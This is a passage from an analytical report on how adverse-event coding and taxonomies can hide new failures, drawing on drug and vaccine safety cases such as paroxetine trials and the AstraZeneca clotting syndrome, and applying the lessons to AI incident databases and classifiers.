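The coding doesn't account for the whole difference, because the reanalysis also included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. Le Noury acknowledges that different decisions about three of the cases would change the totals. But even the company's count of 7 against 1 was hard to notice under a label that suggested moodiness.

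The broader categories also hid psychiatric harm. Keller and colleagues placed psychiatric events under "nervous system" together with headaches and dizziness. Events in that category were about 1.7 times as frequent per patient with paroxetine as with placebo. In the reanalysis, which counted psychiatric events separately, psychiatric events were about 4 times as frequent. The two analyses did not cover exactly the same events, so comparing these ratios gives only a rough measure of the dilution.

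Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding of suicidal events looked deliberate. Whatever the motive, a check on agreement between coders might not have exposed it, because coders who all follow the same misleading convention agree with each other. The problem also extended beyond one trial. *Duty to Warn* describes a review of company reports on four antidepressants, including paroxetine, in which "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" sometimes stood for events that the narratives clearly described as suicide attempts.

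A code can also conceal a reaction unintentionally if it adds an interpretation. The company's dictionary mapped "sore throat" to "pharyngitis", an inflammation. In people taking this type of antidepressant, a sore throat can instead be a sign of dystonia, an involuntary muscle contraction. A code that stays close to the reporter's words allows for both explanations.

Staying close to a report's wording has a drawback too. Under MedDRA's 2011 coding guide, coders were supposed to record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the report stated that the patient intended suicide. The rule keeps coders from guessing, but Schroll and colleagues point out that it makes suicide attempts harder to find. An analyst can compensate by using a grouping that includes self-injury and overdose, but if a coder has recorded "emotional lability", the analyst has to go back to the original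 text.

Le Noury's team could correct the codes because the company had kept that text. But the patients' case report forms ran to about 77,000 pages and were available only through a remote desktop, and one person had to do most of the reading. The team reviewed the forms of 93 patients. For the paroxetine patients in that group, the company's list of adverse events left out 23 of the 159 events on the forms.

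### What AI annotators can establish

AI incident databases usually have no case report forms. Their editors work mainly from news coverage, which often describes the harm in detail but hardly describes the technology.

In an early exercise, annotators had to guess many of the labels. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Experts applied it to 41 incidents, about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time. They marked each label as "known" or "potential", and 51% were "potential".

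A system's goal, such as translation, was nearly always clear from the coverage. Technical causes usually required expert inference, and annotators assigned an average of 3.8 per incident. To help, the procedure had annotators look up earlier incidents with the same goal and consider the methods and failures recorded there. This is a reasonable way to guess with so little information, but it makes annotators more likely to explain new incidents with old causes. They could at least create a new label when no existing one fitted.

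Some of this uncertainty would persist even if a law required companies to report incidents, as the database's editors explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). A developer's logs may be incomplete or lost, and a customer may have modified the system. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

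It isn't always clear where one incident ends and another begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards, as some children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Crashes involving the same model of self-driving car pose the opposite problem, because the reports may lack the technical details needed to tell their causes apart.

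Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people judge harm differently depending on their cultural and personal experience. More detailed categories would not solve this. If the report doesn't include the reason a system failed, a finer list of technical causes only gives annotators more options to guess from. Marking labels as known or potential is a sensible compromise, since analysts can then count the two kinds separately.

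People can agree very well on a few broad categories. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorted failures in measuring AI systems into six classes. An outside engineer, given only the definitions, matched the author's choice on all 20 incidents tested. These included four ambiguous cases, one of them involving invented legal citations, that seemed to fit one class by mechanism and another by consequences. With only 20 incidents tested, the true agreement rate could still be around 86%.

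### How accurately language models classify incidents

Language models now do much of the coding. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the classifier behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database. A Claude model summarises the reports and assigns categories in one request. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm from the summary alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. The model also records a short reason for every decision. Early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

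MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on 10 incidents. The experts worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer. On the seven broad risk domains, most models matched that answer about as often as the experts had matched each other before the discussion. On the 24 subdomains, the leading models fell about one incident short of the experts' initial agreement.

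This doesn't show that coding into 24 categories is nearly as easy as coding into seven, because 10 incidents can't represent 24 subdomains and each incident counted for 10 percentage points. Agreement among the experts, the human standard, was also modest on some judgments. For severity, their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The type of judgement seemed to matter more than the number of categories. Models did worst at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight models did worse than chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every taxonomy, but it was tested on the same 10 incidents used to improve the instructions.

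*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) made a similar comparison on two topics, injuries from autonomous vehicles and AI chatbots, and also used agreement between people as the standard. The researchers call the result a sanity check because they ran one model once and had only three or four model-person pairs to compare on each topic. One pair agreed perfectly, which made them suspect that the labels had leaked during the rating.

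In the largest test, accuracy varied widely between categories at the same level of detail. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of security risk or mark them "out of scope". The models were right 93% of the time when they labelled an incident as prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, but 13% of the time when they labelled one as a weakness in the databases that some AI systems search by meaning.

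Lambros and Wilson attribute the variation to how clearly each category is defined against similar ones. The models were right about exposure of a system's hidden instructions only 31% of the time, because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could belong to three categories, and human reviewers also struggled to tell those categories apart. By the European Medicines Agency's test, an analyst should probably count those three categories together.

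For detection, a model's consistency may matter more than its accuracy. If a model files every case of a new failure under the same wrong category, that category's count still rises and an investigator may read the reports. Random errors scatter the cases across categories. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Switching models could create a false jump in the counts, so MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model. Using models makes reclassification affordable, but it still requires the original reports.

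### Forcing new events into familiar categories

A model can't label an event as new if its instructions require it to choose an existing category. MIT's pilot required the model to choose exactly one category from each taxonomy. MIT suggests that future versions could score each category's relevance, which would at least distinguish a clear match from a weak one.

Even when "none of these" is an option, models may not use it. In the OWASP study, human reviewers placed about 38% of a test set of 1,200 incidents outside the taxonomy. One classifier never chose "out of scope", so it assigned all of them a risk category. A stronger model identified 49% of these out-of-scope incidents but misfiled the rest, more than 200. The models compared dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

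This is only indirect evidence about novel failures, because many of the out-of-scope incidents were familiar harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools. A more relevant result comes from Lambros and Wilson, who applied their method to 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

A taxonomy can also lack categories for common events without anyone noticing. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify how organisations and others responded to AI incidents. They started from an MIT list of ways to reduce AI risks and added four categories, for responses such as lawsuits, restrictions and denials. The new subcategories received 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the database. A classifier limited to the original list would have had to misfile or ignore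 those responses, and the missing categories might not have been apparent from its output.

Voting on labels can remove the remaining signs that an incident fits the categories poorly. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, when a model classifies articles about one event differently, the event takes the most common label. The OWASP researchers instead recorded whether their three models agreed, split two to one or gave three different answers. Three different answers may mean that the incident is badly described or that the categories don't cover it, so investigators could reasonably read those reports first.

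## What happens when a new failure fits no category?

Coders usually record an unfamiliar event under the names of its familiar parts. They did so with the blood clots and low platelet counts that followed some doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. The combination was strange because platelets help blood clot, so a shortage normally causes bleeding.

### How regulators found the clotting syndrome

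According to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021), the clinical trials had not suggested any link between the vaccine and clots, and had recorded no adverse events of low platelets among vaccinated participants.

Austria suspended one batch of the vaccine on 7 March after reports of clots. An observed-to-expected analysis the next day found no increased risk of clots. On 11 March, Denmark paused its use of the vaccine, and a search of EudraVigilance with the standardised query for clotting events returned 269 reports, 45 of them fatal. Most of the reports came from the UK. The median age was 70, so someone skimming the list would mostly have seen clots in older people, who often have them anyway.

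The 30 reports from the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) looked more worrying. Seven people aged 24 to 60 had died. Coders had used separate terms for clots in the veins of the brain, liver and intestine, and in the arteries of the neck. Six reports also included low platelets. The query retrieved only reports with a clotting term, so those six already combined the two conditions, but the summary listed low platelets as just one of several other events.

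On 13 March, Norway issued a rapid alert about three people aged 30 to 49 who had both low platelets and cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the large veins that drain the brain. Two days later, Germany's Paul Ehrlich Institute described seven more people with clots and low platelets, including six women with sinus clots. The institute also compared observed and expected counts for sinus clots alone and found more cases than chance would explain. EMA then shifted its attention from clots in general to these rare forms.

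On 18 March, the agency's safety committee concluded that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots, as Belgium's regulator, AFMPS (2021), reported. But the committee also found that rare clotting disorders were more frequent than expected, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation.

Dilution explains how both can be true. By 16 March, 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and regulators had 18 reports of sinus clots, according to Technology Networks' *Oxford–AstraZeneca Vaccine Not Associated With Overall Risk of Thromboembolic Events, Says EMA*. The table estimates how many cases 20 million people would normally have in two weeks. The background rates for sinus clots come from EMA, and those for sinus clots with low platelets come from *Case Definition Companion Guide for Thrombosis with Thrombocytopenia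 Syndrome (TTS)* (Law, Sturkenboom and Rojo Villaescusa, 2024). The rate for all vein clots is a round figure for illustration.

| What the analyst counts | Usual cases per million people a year | Expected among 20 million in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All clots in veins | 1,000 | About 770 |
| Sinus clots | 2 to 15.7 | 1.5 to 12 |
| Sinus clots with low platelets | 0.1 to 2 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

Eighteen extra cases on top of 770 would be less than one standard deviation, and doctors don't report many ordinary clots. For sinus clots alone, the result depends on the background rate. At the highest rate, chance would produce 18 or more cases about 6% of the time. The signal is much clearer for the combination. Norway and Germany had already reported nine cases between them, and even at the highest rate, chance would produce nine or more among all 20 million people only about 3 times in 100,000.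 An analyst in March 2021 probably couldn't have done this calculation, because few people had a reason to measure how often an unnamed combination occurs.

Such comparisons should also cover equal periods of time. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* reports 169 sinus clots among 34 million vaccinated people by early April, or 5 per million, and suggests that this may be within the background range of 2 to 16 per million. But that range is for a whole year. In two weeks, even the highest rate would produce only about 21 sinus clots among 34 million people.

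Once doctors and regulators knew what to look for, they needed very few reports to act. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes how US authorities paused that vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus, from 13 to 23 April after six reports of sinus clots with low platelets. *Trends in reporting embolic and thrombotic events after COVID-19 vaccination*, an analysis of US reports through 18 June, found that nine clotting terms were reported disproportionately often with adenovirus vaccines, and sinus clots had one of the highest ratios. A routine test on a narrow term could therefore detect part of the syndrome, although publicity had probably brought in extra reports by June.

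### A name, then a code

Some doctors called the condition "vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia". The Brighton Collaboration, which writes standard definitions for vaccine safety research, avoided that term in its first search for cases because the name implies a cause. The group's *TTS Interim Case Definition* (2021) instead uses "thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome", and a patient can meet the definition without having had a vaccine. This was sensible because researchers can't use a category that accepts only vaccinated people to find out how often the condition occurs without vaccination.

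MedDRA version 24.0 came out on 1 March 2021, six days before Austria suspended the batch, and the next regular release wasn't due until September. Law and colleagues state that the syndrome had no preferred term before then. In the meantime, AstraZeneca searched for cases by combining 20 terms for low platelets with 383 terms for clots. This search was possible only because coders had recorded both conditions in detail. Hospitals that use the American version of the International Classification of Diseases had no code covering the syndrome until October 2023.

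Some countries hardly detected it. By the end of August 2021, reporting rates ranged from 0.2 per million doses in Asian countries to 17.6 in Nordic countries, according to *Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events*. Part of the difference may be biological, but the article also describes how countries with limited diagnostic capacity struggled to find cases early on, when there was no clear case definition.

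### Looking for terms that occur together

AstraZeneca's search required someone to have described the combination already. Software could in principle look for undescribed combinations by testing every pair of terms. MedDRA's preferred terms form about 327 million pairs. Even with that many, testing pairs instead of single terms would raise the Bonferroni threshold for one product only modestly, from about 4.6 standard deviations to 6.3. The greater difficulty is that a syndrome may involve a dozen terms, and each report may mention only a few.

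The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages VigiBase, tried a method that doesn't require reports to match exactly. Three countries had raised concerns about human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines in 2013. Japan reported a chronic pain syndrome, Denmark reported postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up, and the Netherlands reported long-lasting fatigue. In *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016) suspected that people were using different terms for similar conditions.

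The researchers applied latent class analysis to 39,953 reports that each had at least two preferred terms. This method assumes that each report belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own probability for every term. In one group, 60% of reports might mention headache and 2% a rash, while in another these figures might be reversed. The software starts by assigning reports to groups at random. It then calculates each group's probabilities, reassigns the reports to fit them, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Different random starts can give different groups, so the researchers ran the procedure 100 times. They put reports in the same cluster only if those reports shared a group in at least 90 of the runs.

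The result was 4,116 clusters, of which only 54 had five or more reports. The four largest held 71% of all the reports and described reactions already on the label, such as fainting or a sore arm. Two doctors reviewed the clusters and identified four smaller ones, totaling 694 reports, that resembled the concerns of 2013. Headache and dizziness were common in all four, together with fatigue or fainting. Only 15% of the 694 reports named one of the suspected diagnoses, so a search by diagnosis would have missed the rest.

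Clustering missed reports too. The four clusters contained 61 of the 106 HPV vaccine reports that named POTS, but only 15 of the 76 that named Japan's pain syndrome. An organisation that relied on clusters alone would have missed most of the pain syndrome reports.

A European review in 2015 had examined the syndromes one at a time. According to Chandler and colleagues, the companies' searches for undiagnosed cases in that review added fewer reports than the diagnoses had found, whereas the clusters added more. This comparison favours clustering, but the researchers already knew which symptoms interested them when they chose the four clusters. It does not test whether a doctor reading the clusters without that knowledge would have picked the same ones.

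The researchers also checked whether the pattern was unusual for a vaccine. Headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting appeared in 1.3% of HPV vaccine reports from females aged 9 to 25, compared with 0.53% of reports for other vaccines, a ratio of 2.44. Excluding Japan and Denmark lowered the ratio only to 2.28. Both ratios are probably a little high, because the researchers chose this combination after finding it in the same HPV vaccine reports.

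The 2015 review concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link with POTS or the pain syndrome. Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019), in *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports after human papillomavirus (HPV)*, also cite a nationwide Norwegian study that found no increased risk of chronic fatigue syndrome. They applied latent class analysis to 963 serious reports from Denmark and found four clusters. One cluster had 130 reports, 95% of which arrived after the start of 2015, a period that included a television documentary about girls who became ill after vaccination. They think media attention probably prompted many of these reports. People who have seen the same programme may describe their symptoms in similar ways, and software can't distinguish those similarities from signs of a shared illness.

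The method also handles rare terms poorly. In the Danish version, fitting *m* clusters to *k* terms requires at least *mk* + *m* − 1 reports. Four clusters and all 1,144 terms would have required 4,579 reports, almost five times as many as the researchers had. They used 192 terms and left out rarer ones. If a coder had used an unusual term for a new kind of reaction, that term would probably have dropped out of the analysis.

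### Searching the original words

Clustering still depends on how people assigned the codes. Health departments can avoid this by searching the short notes, such as "cough and nasal congestion × 2 days", that nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. Software normally sorts these notes into a few syndromes, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness, and counts the notes in each. Nobles, Lall and colleagues point out in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (2022) that these syndromes can dilute or split the signal of a new outbreak, just as MedDRA's categories can.

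Pre-syndromic surveillance looks for unusual groups of patients without assigning them to existing syndromes. Nobles and colleagues built a system that first learns 25 topics, or sets of words that tend to occur together, from past notes. These topics represent ordinary reasons for a visit. The system then learns 25 more from the latest notes, making them as different as possible from the first 25. It scans the new topics for groups of patients who arrived within one to three hours of each other, at one hospital or across the city, in any age range. It uses simulations to correct for the number of groups examined, as a tree-based scan does.

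The researchers tested the system on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals from 2010 to 2016. They compared it with a method that looks for individual keywords appearing more often. Staff at the city's health department rated the 500 strongest clusters from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Result | Topic method | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters among the top 500 | 320 | 246 |
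| Highly relevant clusters among the top 200 | 26 | 17 |
| Clusters to read to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |

"Meaningful" includes car accidents and other events that the department did not need to investigate, so the second row is a better guide to practical value. Only about one in eight of the topic method's top 200 clusters was highly relevant, but 200 clusters over six years is still a light reading load.

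Neither method used the department's fixed syndromes, so this test can't show which approach finds more, though individual cases give some idea. Neill's *Pre-syndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* describes a cluster of nine people who arrived at one hospital within 17 minutes after drinking tainted coffee. They would hardly have changed a citywide count of gastrointestinal illness, but the staff who saw nine such patients in a row presumably noticed the cluster without software.

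After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, epidemiologists read through emergency department data by hand and noticed more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen". They created a new syndrome called "needs medication", for patients who could not get their usual treatment. When Nobles and colleagues later ran their system on the same period, it found similar groups without help.

COVID-19 allowed a rough comparison with existing categories. The researchers learned the ordinary topics from visits in January and February 2020, then searched the next four months for clusters. Of the 33 strongest clusters, at least 30 were related to COVID-19, and 32 came from newly learned topics, so a scan of the old topics alone would have found only one. However, the old topics are a substitute for the department's own syndromes, which the researchers did not test. The earliest of the 33 was on 17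 March, more than two weeks after the city's first confirmed case. Weaker clusters may have appeared sooner, but these results don't show an early warning.

The delay was partly due to how common the symptoms were. For much of the period, the system assigned coughs and fevers to its old topics, and it formed new topics around them only when many patients arrived together. Nobles and colleagues expect this to make small outbreaks with common symptoms harder to detect. A new problem can therefore go unnoticed in a familiar category whether the system uses free text or fixed codes.

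Inconsistent wording also causes trouble. Neill lists about 60 variants of "vomit" and "vomiting" that each appeared more than 15 times in the New York data. Software can correct most misspellings, but if two hospitals use different words for a new event, the system may split the cases between two topics.

In a second experiment, health department staff could tell the system which kinds of cluster to monitor and which to ignore. Over nine months of data, their feedback raised the number of highly relevant clusters from 32 to 49 and cut the number resembling unwanted ones from 78 to 3. Topics that staff had asked to monitor produced 18 of the 49. The other 31 came from new topics, about as many as the 32 found without feedback. The increase therefore came mostly from better detection of events that staff had already seen, although the number of different event types also rose, from 18 to 24.

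Ignoring a topic is risky if a new problem resembles an old nuisance. A department that ignores car accidents might miss a series of crashes caused by a new fault in one car model. Anyone who applies this kind of clustering to AI conversations and logs will also have to choose which topics to ignore.

### The residual category

Most taxonomies also have a category for reports that fit nowhere else. MedDRA has headings that end in "NEC", for "not elsewhere classified", and simpler schemes have "other". If coders use such a category honestly, it is the obvious place to look for a novel failure mode. Whether anyone finds one there depends largely on the category's size and what else is in it.

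Suppose a new failure adds 12 reports a month to "other". If the category normally receives 4, the total of 16 passes the threshold of 14 from the earlier example, and one person can read all 16 in an afternoon. If it normally receives 400, the extra reports raise the total by only 0.6 standard deviations. Reading all 412 at five minutes each would take more than 34 hours a month, so staff are likely to stop reading them when they get busy.

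Vague reports make the "other" category larger. During the search for clots, EMA set aside two reports coded as "coagulopathy", a general word for a clotting disorder, because they contained too little information. Of the 30 reports from the European Economic Area, 14 also had limited information. A vague report and a detailed account of something new may both end up under "other", but someone needs to ask the reporter for more detail about the first, while an expert needs to read the second. An organisation can separate them with two codes, "not enough information" and "no suitable category". A third code, for familiar events outside the taxonomy's scope, would have covered many of the reports that human reviewers placed outside the OWASP categories.

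Coders can also add a short phrase that describes the event and name the category they almost chose. These notes take seconds to write, and a list of them is much quicker to read than the full reports. If four coders independently write "kept going after the user said stop", someone will probably notice the pattern. That person needs a regular time to read the list and the authority to request a new category, or the observation may lead to no change.

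The share of reports coded "other" is worth tracking but easy to misread. An increase from 3% to 6% may come from a new failure, a new coder or a change in who submits reports. A low share can be a bad sign if managers treat "other" as sloppy work, because coders will then force new events into the nearest existing category.

Clustering software also leaves some reports outside any large group. In the HPV vaccine analysis, 4,062 of the 4,116 clusters had fewer than five reports. Most of these small clusters probably mean nothing, but a new syndrome would start out as one of them.

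### Estimating what is still unseen

The reports in a database contain some information about the types of failure that have not appeared yet. If almost every new report is of a known type, there are probably few surprises left. If many types have appeared only once, more are probably on the way. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

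chance that the next report is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of reports

If a database has 200 reports and 12 types have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new type is 12 / 200, or 6%. Over the next 50 reports, an analyst should expect about three whose type has not appeared before.

This works because we can treat a report removed at random as the next to arrive. It would be of an unseen type only if no other report shared its type. That is true of 12 of the 200 reports, so the chance is 6%.

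The estimate is rough for a small database. Its uncertainty also depends on how many types have appeared exactly twice. With 8 such types, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%.

Merging categories lowers the estimate but does not make failures more predictable. The table uses invented figures for the same 200 reports at three levels of detail.

| Level | Categories in use | Categories seen exactly once | Estimate |
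|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 48 | 12 | 6% |
| Middle | 15 | 2 | 1% |
| Broad | 5 | 0 | 0% |

About 6% of future reports will still describe something that would be new at the narrow level, but the taxonomy looks complete at the broad level because each of those reports fits an existing category. An "other" category has the same effect at any level of detail, because once it contains two reports, further surprises don't count as new types. To get a useful estimate, an analyst has to give each distinct kind of event in "other" its own temporary label.

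Errors can also raise the estimate. If coders use five terms for one kind of failure, some of those terms may appear only once, although nothing new has happened. The estimate is most useful when categories are narrow and coders apply them consistently, which is hard to do.

The Danish HPV vaccine data allow a rough calculation with real reports. They contain 15,949 entries and 1,144 different terms, 857 of which appeared in five or fewer reports. Ward and colleagues don't say how many terms appeared only once, but at most 857 did, so the estimate is at most 857 / 15,949, or 5.4%. An unseen term here would usually be one already in MedDRA that nobody had yet reported after this vaccine. The estimate measures novelty relative to the categories in use, so it misses events that coders can't record as different.

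The estimate also assumes that future reports come from the same mixture of events as past ones. That is reasonable for a vaccine that has been in use for years, but much less so after a new product is released, when the true chance of a surprise is likely to be higher than the estimate.

### When to add, split or retire a category

MedDRA's maintenance organisation, the MSSO, adds terms mainly when users ask for them. Users submit requests online, and medical officers review each one with an international panel. For the September 2022 release, the MSSO processed 1,083 requests and approved 871 (MedDRA MSSO, 2022). That release changed only the two lowest levels of the hierarchy, which limited the disruption to counts at broader levels.

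The emergency release for COVID-19 in April 2020 went further and added a new high level term, "Coronavirus infections". Later releases added terms for infections before birth and for long COVID, as understanding of the disease improved. O’Hare and colleagues report that some countries were slow to adopt the updates because their approval procedures and technical readiness differed. During the delay, coders in two countries may record the same illness differently, and a gap between their counts may reflect only when each country installed the new version.

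The clotting syndrome had to wait for a regular release, but this probably did little harm because analysts could already find cases by combining existing terms. No combination of old terms could separate COVID-19 from other respiratory infections. An urgent new code seems justified when no combination of existing codes can describe an event. In other cases, an analyst can save a search that combines old codes on the day someone describes the problem, and can freely change or delete it later. A permanent category can follow once coders can recognise the event from an ordinary report.

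A category is worth splitting if investigators would respond differently to its parts and coders can tell those parts apart. But a split can create false signals. Suppose a category receives 40 reports a month, and the maintainers divide it into A, with 30, and B, with 10. In the database, reports in A appear to have fallen by a quarter, and reports in B appear to have started suddenly. The algorithm that EMA staff tested for sudden increases would flag B for at least three months, because B would have too little history for a forecast. The apparent fall in A is more dangerous because it can hide a new failure. If a new failure added 8 reports a month to A, the total would be 38, still below the original 40.

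The simplest protection is to keep A and B under a common heading, so that analysts can still compare the total of 40 with earlier years. To get a history for B, someone still has to recode old reports from their original text, although a sample may be enough. If coders reread 200 old reports and place 50 of them in B, then B made up about a quarter of the old category, with a 95% interval from 19% to 31%. That is precise enough to show whether B has recently doubled, but not whether it has risen by a tenth.

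Even with perfect recoding, a new category can attract reports because the failure now has a name. Doctors who had read about the clotting syndrome were more likely to check a patient's platelets and to report what they found. If reports increase after a category is added, the cause may therefore be more harm, more attention or both. Analysts need the date of each revision alongside the counts to judge which is more likely.

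Persistent confusion between two categories is a better reason to retire one than low use is. Merging the two loses only a distinction that coders were not making reliably, whereas a nearly empty category takes little work to keep and makes a few new reports easy to notice. If the maintainers keep the old codes on existing reports and merge the categories only for counting, they can undo the merge when someone finds a way to tell the two apart.

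## How detailed are today's AI incident taxonomies, and what could they miss?

Today's AI incident taxonomies have dozens of categories, while MedDRA, the terminology used to code drug side effects, has more than 25,000 preferred terms. But AI databases also hold far fewer reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that sorts about 1,600 incidents into 24 subdomains, or about 67 per subdomain. The UK's Yellow Card data on drug side effects had about 120 records per preferred term. The AI taxonomy is therefore finer relative to the number of reports. Whether it can reveal a new failure depends more on which differences its categories capture than on how fine it is.

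### What each scheme classifies

Some schemes classify the harm, some the cause, and some the system involved. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three sets of labels, from CSET, MIT, and the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) project.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies the harm in AI incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an annotator must find an entity that experienced a harm and be able to link that harm directly to an AI system's behaviour. CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so that researchers can study risks without counting them as actual harm (CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm*, 2023). Other fields cover the sector, the system's autonomy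 and whether the incident happened during a test. Two annotators classify every incident independently, which is careful but slow. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels in a database of more than 750.

GMF has three open lists, for goals, methods and technical causes of failure. Pittaras and McGregor kept the labels general, such as "clustering" rather than a particular clustering method. GMF labels covered 188 incidents in 2024.

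MIT's domain taxonomy divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its causal taxonomy classifies harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each factor has three possible values, including "other", which makes 27 combinations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes a separate scale that rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

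The OECD's monitor collects incidents from the news. Its fields resemble the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) summarises that framework in five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and its task and output. The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria. These are items of information to collect about an incident, not kinds of failure, so their number is a poor measure of how finely the framework distinguishes failures.

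AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies, labels its entries by sector, technology, purpose and impact. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) develops a more detailed list of harms from a large collection of documented incidents and tests it with crowdsourced annotators. The list is the most detailed of these schemes, with 69 subcategories.

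| Scheme | What it classifies | Categories | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm, with details of the system and setting | Tangible and intangible harm, each subdivided | 214 labelled by 2024 |
| GMF | Purpose, technology and technical cause | Three open lists | 188 labelled by 2024 |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Kind of risk | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | About 1,600 in MIT's tracker |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause, intent and timing | 3 answers to each of 3 questions | About 1,600 in MIT's tracker |
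| OECD monitor | Harm, system and context | 5 dimensions in the related framework | At least 7,027 in the monitor |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Harm | 9 categories, 69 subcategories | More than 2,200 in the repository |

### Where the incidents fall

The AI Incident Database displays MIT's labels for part of its collection. The table compares a 2025 snapshot from the database with a July 2026 copy. Domains 5 and 6 share a row because the pages list only the five largest domains.

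| MIT domain | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 200 | 219 |
| 2. Privacy and security | 70 | 76 |
| 3. Misinformation | 92 | 109 |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 |
| 5 and 6. Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms | 80 | 40 |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 270 | 261 |
| Total | 869 | 988 |

In 2025, the largest domain was the broad category "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Misuse had overtaken it by July 2026, and also ranks above it in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's larger set of incidents. The AI systems in that larger set are most commonly used to make deepfake videos.

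Some of the changes in the table must come from relabelling or deletion, because new incidents can't make a category smaller. The number of incidents attributed to humans also fell, from 375 to 281, while the total rose by 119. An analyst who compared the two copies without allowing for this might conclude that people were causing less harm with AI. A language model assigns these labels, so a new model or new instructions could have changed the labels on hundreds of old incidents at once.

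The subdomains are also less detailed in practice than you would expect from their number. In July 2026, five of the 23 subdomains on the database's list held 76% of the incidents. Two incidents picked at random would share a subdomain about 14% of the time, as they would in a taxonomy with seven equally common categories.

The largest subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness", with 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7. It covers any AI system that fails to perform reliably, which includes a car that misreads a stop sign and might include a chatbot that invents a refund policy. The remaining eight incidents are spread across the other subdomains, which cover AI that pursues its own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems.

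This difference in size greatly affects detection. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month, according to Atherton (2026). If new incidents followed the July proportions, the robustness subdomain would receive about 13 a month and the four small subdomains about 0.4 combined. After correcting for 24 tests, an analyst would need 25 incidents in a month to flag the robustness subdomain, but only 4 to flag the small group.

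Even a clear excess could come from the editors' choices. Atherton explains that some of the 148 additions came from working through older reporting, which can produce pronounced clusters, such as a collection of reports from Kosovo. An analyst should therefore check when the events happened, not only when they entered the database.

### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting schemes have even fewer categories. The table summarises the triggers and deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues describe for Article 73 of the EU AI Act and for California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models.

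| Law | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
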